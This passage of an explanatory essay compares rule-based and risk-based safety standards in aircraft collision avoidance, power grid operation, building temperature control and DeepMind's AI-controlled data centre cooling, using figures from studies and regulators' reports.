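| Each has a 10% chance of ignoring every advisory | 134 | 119 | 195 | 211 |

TCAS and ACAS Xa both prevented almost every near collision when both aircraft flew straight and both pilots responded in the standard way. In encounters where the only maneuvers were turns, ACAS Xa was far better than TCAS, as long as the pilots responded. In the most complex encounters, ACAS Xa was slightly better, but not when the pilots' responses varied.

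Whether pilots followed advisories mattered more than which system they used. With either system, replacing pilots who always respond with pilots who sometimes ignore every advisory added more than 110 near collisions per 10,000 runs, while the gap between TCAS and ACAS Xa was never more than about 20. Training pilots, or letting the autopilot carry out the advisories as some Airbus aircraft can, might prevent more collisions than improving the table used to choose advisories.

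Responding late to an advisory can be worse than ignoring it. Stroeve's *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* gives an example with two descending aircraft that both have ACAS Xa. When one pilot ignored the advisories, the aircraft passed 450 ft apart vertically. When that pilot responded late, the manoeuvre and a new advisory to descend put that pilot's aircraft in the other's path, causing a near collision.

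Sensor errors mattered less than pilots did, but earlier safety estimates had not fully accounted for them. Validation studies usually simulate each encounter once without altimeter errors, then add a random error to the final vertical distance. This assumes that a small altimeter error changes the distance only slightly, but it can also change which advisory TCAS gives. In one encounter, the same flight paths led to a vertical distance of 1,380 ft in one run and 53 ft in another, because TCAS advised a climb in the first and a faster descent in the second.

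When Stroeve included altimeter errors throughout the simulation, he found that the usual method underestimated near collisions in every set of encounters with turns or vertical changes. Its estimates were 5 to 8% too low for TCAS and 9 to 39% too low for ACAS Xa.

Stroeve suggests that developers may have tuned ACAS Xa on estimates made with the usual method, which would have favoured advisories that score well under it. Planners that exploit errors in a learned model have a similar problem. TCAS's general rules would be less vulnerable because nobody optimized them in such detail. This explanation is plausible, but Stroeve did not test it.

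An error of this size would not reverse the Lincoln Laboratory result. If the 1.48% risk ratio for ACAS X were 39% too low, the true figure would be about 2.4%, still below the 3.60% for TCAS. But such an error could matter for the European estimate of a 16 to 24% benefit. Stroeve draws no final conclusion about which system is safer, because his encounters don't reflect how often each type occurs in real airspace and his version of ACAS Xa was not the latest.

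### ACAS X in service

By October 2025, ACAS Xa had an international standard, and the US Federal Aviation Administration had published the technical order that manufacturers need to build it. Katz and colleagues report that its developers had flown 279 scripted encounters and then tested the system for nine months in ordinary operations across the United States. Regulators still required large aircraft to carry TCAS, which Katz and colleagues expect to remain in use long after ACAS X arrives.

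Engineers are also adapting ACAS X to drones and helicopters. In January 2025 a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C., the first mid-air collision involving a jet airliner anywhere in nine years. Katz and colleagues report that TCAS performed as intended, and they see the accident as a reason to extend collision avoidance to helicopters with the ACAS Xr version.

ACAS Xu, the version for drones, also gives earlier guidance on keeping a distance from other aircraft, and following this guidance strictly can be inefficient. Stroeve simulated a drone crossing the path of another aircraft at a right angle. With a response delay of 12 seconds, the drone turned back and forth and flew an extra 5.1 km before it got past. When the paths met at 45 degrees and both aircraft flew at the same speed, the drone never got past.

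The published standard specifies ACAS Xa's algorithms, and the standards body RTCA distributes the tables separately. But as Stroeve points out, the standard omits the costs the developers used to compute those tables. Engineers who have the tables can test what ACAS Xa advises in any encounter, but they cannot learn from the standard how many unnecessary alerts the developers would accept to prevent one near collision.

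## Power grids, buildings and data centres

Grid operators can put a monetary value on both preventing a power cut and letting one happen. To prevent a cut, they pay for extra fuel or equipment. Economists price a cut using the value of lost load, an estimate of what customers lose for each megawatt-hour (MWh) of electricity they needed but did not get.

### The N-1 rule

Most operators nonetheless start from the N-1 rule, which does not take prices into account. It requires a grid with N components to keep operating after the loss of any one of them. ENTSO-E (2023), the association of European grid operators, defines the rule as the ability to withstand an unexpected failure without violating the grid's security limits. *Towards Stochastic (N-1)-Secure Redispatch* (2025) requires the flow on every power line to stay within its maximum, both in the intact grid and after the loss of any single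 line.

The rule restricts operators to states that pass this check, and the proof assumes that components fail one at a time. The rule gives the same weight to a line that fails every month as to one that fails every 50 years. It does not cover the loss of two lines in the same storm unless the operator adds that pair to the list.

### A town with two lines and one generator

Suppose a town always needs 150 MW. Two lines, each able to carry 100 MW, bring in power at €50 per MWh. A generator in the town can produce 50 MW at €120 per MWh, but takes two hours to start.

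If the town imports all its power, each line carries 75 MW. If one line fails, the other must carry 150 MW, 50 MW over its limit. Under the N-1 rule, the operator must therefore keep the generator running and import only 100 MW. The extra fuel costs 50 × (120 − 50) = €3,500 an hour.

A risk-based operator instead minimizes

cost of prevention + Σ (chance of outage) × (energy not supplied) × (value of lost load)

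where the sum covers the possible outages. According to *Whither probabilistic security management for real-time operation of power systems?* (2016), N-1 is a special case of such a rule, with the allowed risk set to zero and the cost of interruptions left out.

Suppose each line fails once a year on average, and the value of lost load is €10,000 per MWh. The operator leaves the generator off and installs a switch that disconnects 50 MW of customers the moment a line fails. Until the generator starts, those customers go without 100 MWh, a loss of €1 million. Two such failures a year cost an average of €228 an hour.

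Another option is to split the town in half, with each half on its own line. If one line fails, half the town (75 MW) loses power, but the failure can't overload the other line. *Risk-based approach to the Optimal Transmission Switching problem* (Jeanson and Tindemans, 2025) describes this practice on regional grids.

| Method | Extra fuel per hour | Expected loss from power cuts per hour | Expected unserved demand per year |
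|---|---|---|---|
| N-1, generator running | €3,500 | €0 | 0 MWh |
| Generator off, automatic switch | €0 | €228 | 200 MWh |
| Generator off, town split in two | €0 | €342 | 300 MWh |

The table covers only failures of a single line and leaves out the fuel burned during repairs. Using N-1 instead of the switch adds €30.7 million a year in fuel costs and prevents 200 MWh of power cuts. That is about €153,000 per MWh, or 15 times what the customers would lose.

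If a storm raises each line's chance of failure to 1 in 500 per hour, the expected loss with the switch is €4,000 an hour, and running the generator becomes the cheapest option.

The choice between the switch and the generator also depends on the probability that the switch fails, which is small and hard to measure. Suppose that when it fails, the second line overloads and trips, and the disturbance spreads into a regional blackout that costs €1 billion. If the switch fails 1 time in 100, the expected loss in normal weather rises to about €2,500 an hour, still less than the cost of N-1. If it fails 2 times in 100, the expected loss is about €4,800 an hour.

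Splitting the town avoids that problem. Jeanson and Tindemans forbid any overload after a single failure, because an overloaded line can destroy equipment or kill people nearby. Among the layouts that pass, their program chooses the one with the smallest expected loss of supply, so it weighs risk only for power cuts. However, opening one line can make it necessary to open others, because it shifts power onto neighbouring lines.

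### Comparisons on real and test grids

GARPUR, a European research project that ran from 2013 to 2017, compared N-1 with risk-based rules. The French operator RTE simulated a year of operating its grid in south-eastern France, using records from 2013. GARPUR's *Public Summary of D8.2* (2017) reports that strict N-1 cost more than a rule that tolerated some risk, and made very little difference to reliability. Also guarding against some double failures raised the cost further, again for little gain. When the team assumed higher failure rates, the risk-based rule came to resemble N-1.

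The simulation left out voltage problems and treated every failed corrective action as a blackout. The results depended strongly on the assumed chance of such failures, as they do for the town's switch. So the French test is better evidence about the direction of the difference than about its size.

The Norwegian grid operator Statnett compared two ways of reinforcing the power supply to the Stavanger area. *The GARPUR Project* (Wehenkel, Hofmann and colleagues, 2017) reports that the less secure option would save about 25%, or roughly €130 million, mainly through lower investment. The more secure option would reduce the expected cost of power cuts by much less than its extra price. These forecasts depend on the assumed value of lost load.

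Sometimes no plan can satisfy a strict safety rule. In *Risk-Sensitive Security-Constrained Economic Dispatch*, Madavan, Dahlin and colleagues (2025) found that no generation plan for a standard 24-node test grid could keep all customers connected through every possible single-line failure. Their planner therefore adds the conditional value at risk of power cuts, the average over the worst cases, to the cost of generation and reserves. Giving more weight to the worst cases reduced the power cuts and raised the cost.

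They also varied the assumed chance that one particular line would fail.

| Assumed chance of failure | Cost of normal generation per hour | Largest power cut (relative units) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,042.85 | 1.70 |
| 0.001 | $1,042.94 | 0.70 |
| 0.01 | $1,113.93 | 0.51 |

In this example, allowing for a rare failure mattered more than getting its probability right. Including the failure reduced the largest power cut by 59% and added only 9 cents an hour to costs. Raising its estimated probability tenfold reduced the cut by a further 27% and added another $71 an hour. These costs exclude reserve capacity, which may also have changed.

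### Why operators keep N-1

An inspector can repeat an N-1 check with a model of the grid and a list of its components. To check a risk calculation, the inspector must also judge the failure rates, repair times and value of lost load. GARPUR's *Current practices, drivers and barriers for new reliability standards* lists several obstacles to change, including laborious methods, too little reliable data and the difficulty of justifying a probabilistic rule to the public. Operators also see little reason to switch because they are satisfied with the existing rule's results, according to *A Machine-learning based Probabilistic Perspective on Dynamic Security Assessment* (2019).

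Europe's grid operators are adding risk estimates to N-1 rather than replacing it. ENTSO-E (2025) still calls the probabilistic approach complementary to N-1. Swissgrid, the Swiss operator, plans to use a probabilistic approach from operational planning to real-time operation. *Risk-based probabilistic system security assessment* (2026) argues that the current checks can miss rare but severe failures and trigger costly responses to ordinary ones.

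### Britain's price for a rare event

Britain already combines the two methods to control its grid's frequency. The frequency is normally 50 Hz and falls when a power station fails. Heavy spinning machines slow the fall by releasing stored energy, known as inertia, while batteries and other fast services replace the lost power. At 48.8 Hz, automatic switches start disconnecting customers.

After a frequency event in August 2019 affected more than a million customers, Britain introduced a regular report that weighs such risks against the cost of preventing them. Under the policy in its *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* (2025), the National Energy System Operator (NESO) covers the loss of any single generating unit, whatever its probability, but does not pay to cover every simultaneous loss. The report estimates what extra fast response would achieve.

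| Extra response | Extra cost per year | Falls below 49.2 Hz | Falls below 48.8 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | 1 in 7 years | 1 in 26 years |
| 100 MW | £1.61 million | 1 in 13 years | 1 in 29 years |
| 200 MW | £3.23 million | 1 in 23 years | 1 in 30 years |
| 300 MW | £4.84 million | 1 in 28 years | 1 in 31 years |
| 400 MW | £6.45 million | 1 in 30 years | 1 in 32 years |

The first 100 MW costs about £25 million for each fall below 49.2 Hz that it prevents. The second costs about £50 million and the third roughly £200 million. NESO recommended 200 MW, which implies, leaving other benefits aside, that preventing one such fall is worth between £50 million and £200 million.

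Covering every simultaneous loss in the model would add about £20 million to an annual bill of £170 million. But it would sometimes require up to 3,000 MW of fast response, far more than the market could supply.

NESO has already revised the probabilities behind the table once. It had assumed that the larger simultaneous losses happen once in 20 years, but after reviewing events from 2019 to 2024, it changed the estimate to once in 1.3 years. This was the main reason the estimated risk of frequency falling below 49.2 Hz, without extra response, rose from 1 in 27 years to 1 in 7. The cover for single losses stayed the same because it doesn't depend on those probabilities.

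It will be a long time before experience can show whether the new estimates are right. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one event in 23 years takes about 69 years without an event, and the grid will have changed completely by then.

NESO also proposed a lower minimum for inertia. Right after a loss, the frequency falls at a rate of

50 × lost power / (2 × stored energy)

in hertz per second. To keep this rate within 0.5 after a loss of 1.8 GW, the remaining machines must store 90 GVA·s, the unit for inertia. The failed unit takes about 12 with it, so the minimum before the failure is 102. The existing minimum is 120. According to NESO, the lower figure would save £96 million a year and change the risk of a fall below 49.2 Hz only from 1 in 7.28 years to 1 in 7.24. On those figures, the higher minimum prevents about one such event every 1,300 years.

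That comparison covers only the risks in the model. Some companies that responded to NESO's consultation worried about regional differences in inertia and about electrical oscillations, which NESO considered outside the report's immediate scope. In December 2025 the energy regulator, Ofgem, declined to approve the proposals as they stood. In its *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2025), Ofgem asks for more detail on the assumptions and clearer evidence for the probabilities. Keith Bell, an independent reviewer, found most of the factors reasonable but thought they weren't presented clearly enough to give others confidence in the level of risk. In a supplementary report, NESO defends the model as based on established theory and points out that its control room uses the same underlying functions.

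### Heating and cooling buildings

A room that is slightly too warm for an hour does little harm, so temperature control in buildings is a good place to accept some risk. Comfort standards allow roughly 70 kelvin-hours of violations a year, equivalent to 70 hours at one degree outside the permitted range.

In *Use of model predictive control and weather forecasts*, Oldewurtel, Parisio and colleagues (2012) simulated a year of heating, cooling, lighting and blinds in single rooms. They first compared ordinary rule-based control with an ideal controller that knew the weather in advance. Rule-based control used over 40% more energy than the ideal controller in more than half of the 1,280 combinations of building, equipment and location.

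They then tested two controllers that used real weather forecasts. The deterministic one treated the forecast as exact. It typically violated the comfort limits more than rule-based control did, and both exceeded 70 kelvin-hours of violations. This is expected of a planner that ignores uncertainty, because the optimal plan often holds the room right at the limit, where any error in the wrong direction causes a violation.

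The other controller put a chance constraint on comfort violations. A safety margin for forecast errors grows quickly with the length of the plan and can waste a lot of energy. To keep this margin small, the controller accounted for its ability to correct for forecast errors later. In all six cases tested, it kept violations below 70 kelvin-hours and used less energy than rule-based control. It also had fewer violations than rule-based control in four of the cases.

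More comfort took more energy. In one building, reducing comfort violations from 70 to 40 kelvin-hours a year increased energy use by 10%. Energy use also depended on forecast quality, and rose in all six cases when the controller assumed that the last 24 hours of weather would repeat.

Oldewurtel and colleagues chose test cases with typical to large potential savings and gave their controllers advance information about when people would be in the room. Both choices favour predictive control. The study also had no controller with a worst-case guarantee, so it shows the benefit of allowing for uncertainty but not how much performance is lost by requiring proof of safety.

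### Cooling Google's data centres

Overheated servers are a more serious problem. In 2018 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind let an AI system directly control the cooling in several data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how it worked. Every five minutes, neural networks used readings from thousands of sensors to predict how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system discarded actions in which it had low confidence, then chose the one predicted to use the least energy while staying within a list of safety limits. The data centre's separate control system checked the chosen action against its own limits before carrying it out.

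These checks restricted the planner but did not prove that its actions were safe, because the predictions came from learned networks. If the AI system broke a safety limit, control passed automatically to a neutral state. Operators could also return to the ordinary rules at any time.

Google deliberately kept the system within a narrower operating range than it could have used, but the energy needed per unit of cooling was still 12% below its historical level at launch and about 30% below it nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to more data, as training examples grew from about 12 million to more than 80 million. They planned to widen the limits later, so the system apparently made most of this gain within the original ones. With more data, the system may also have discarded fewer harmless actions for low confidence, though Gamble and Gao do not report how many it discarded.

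They acknowledge that the narrow range reduced energy savings, but they don't say by how much. Engineers could estimate the loss without risk by comparing the predicted energy use of the best action inside the limits with that of the best action outside them. The estimate would be rough, because the networks have the least data on conditions in which the system has never been allowed to operate.
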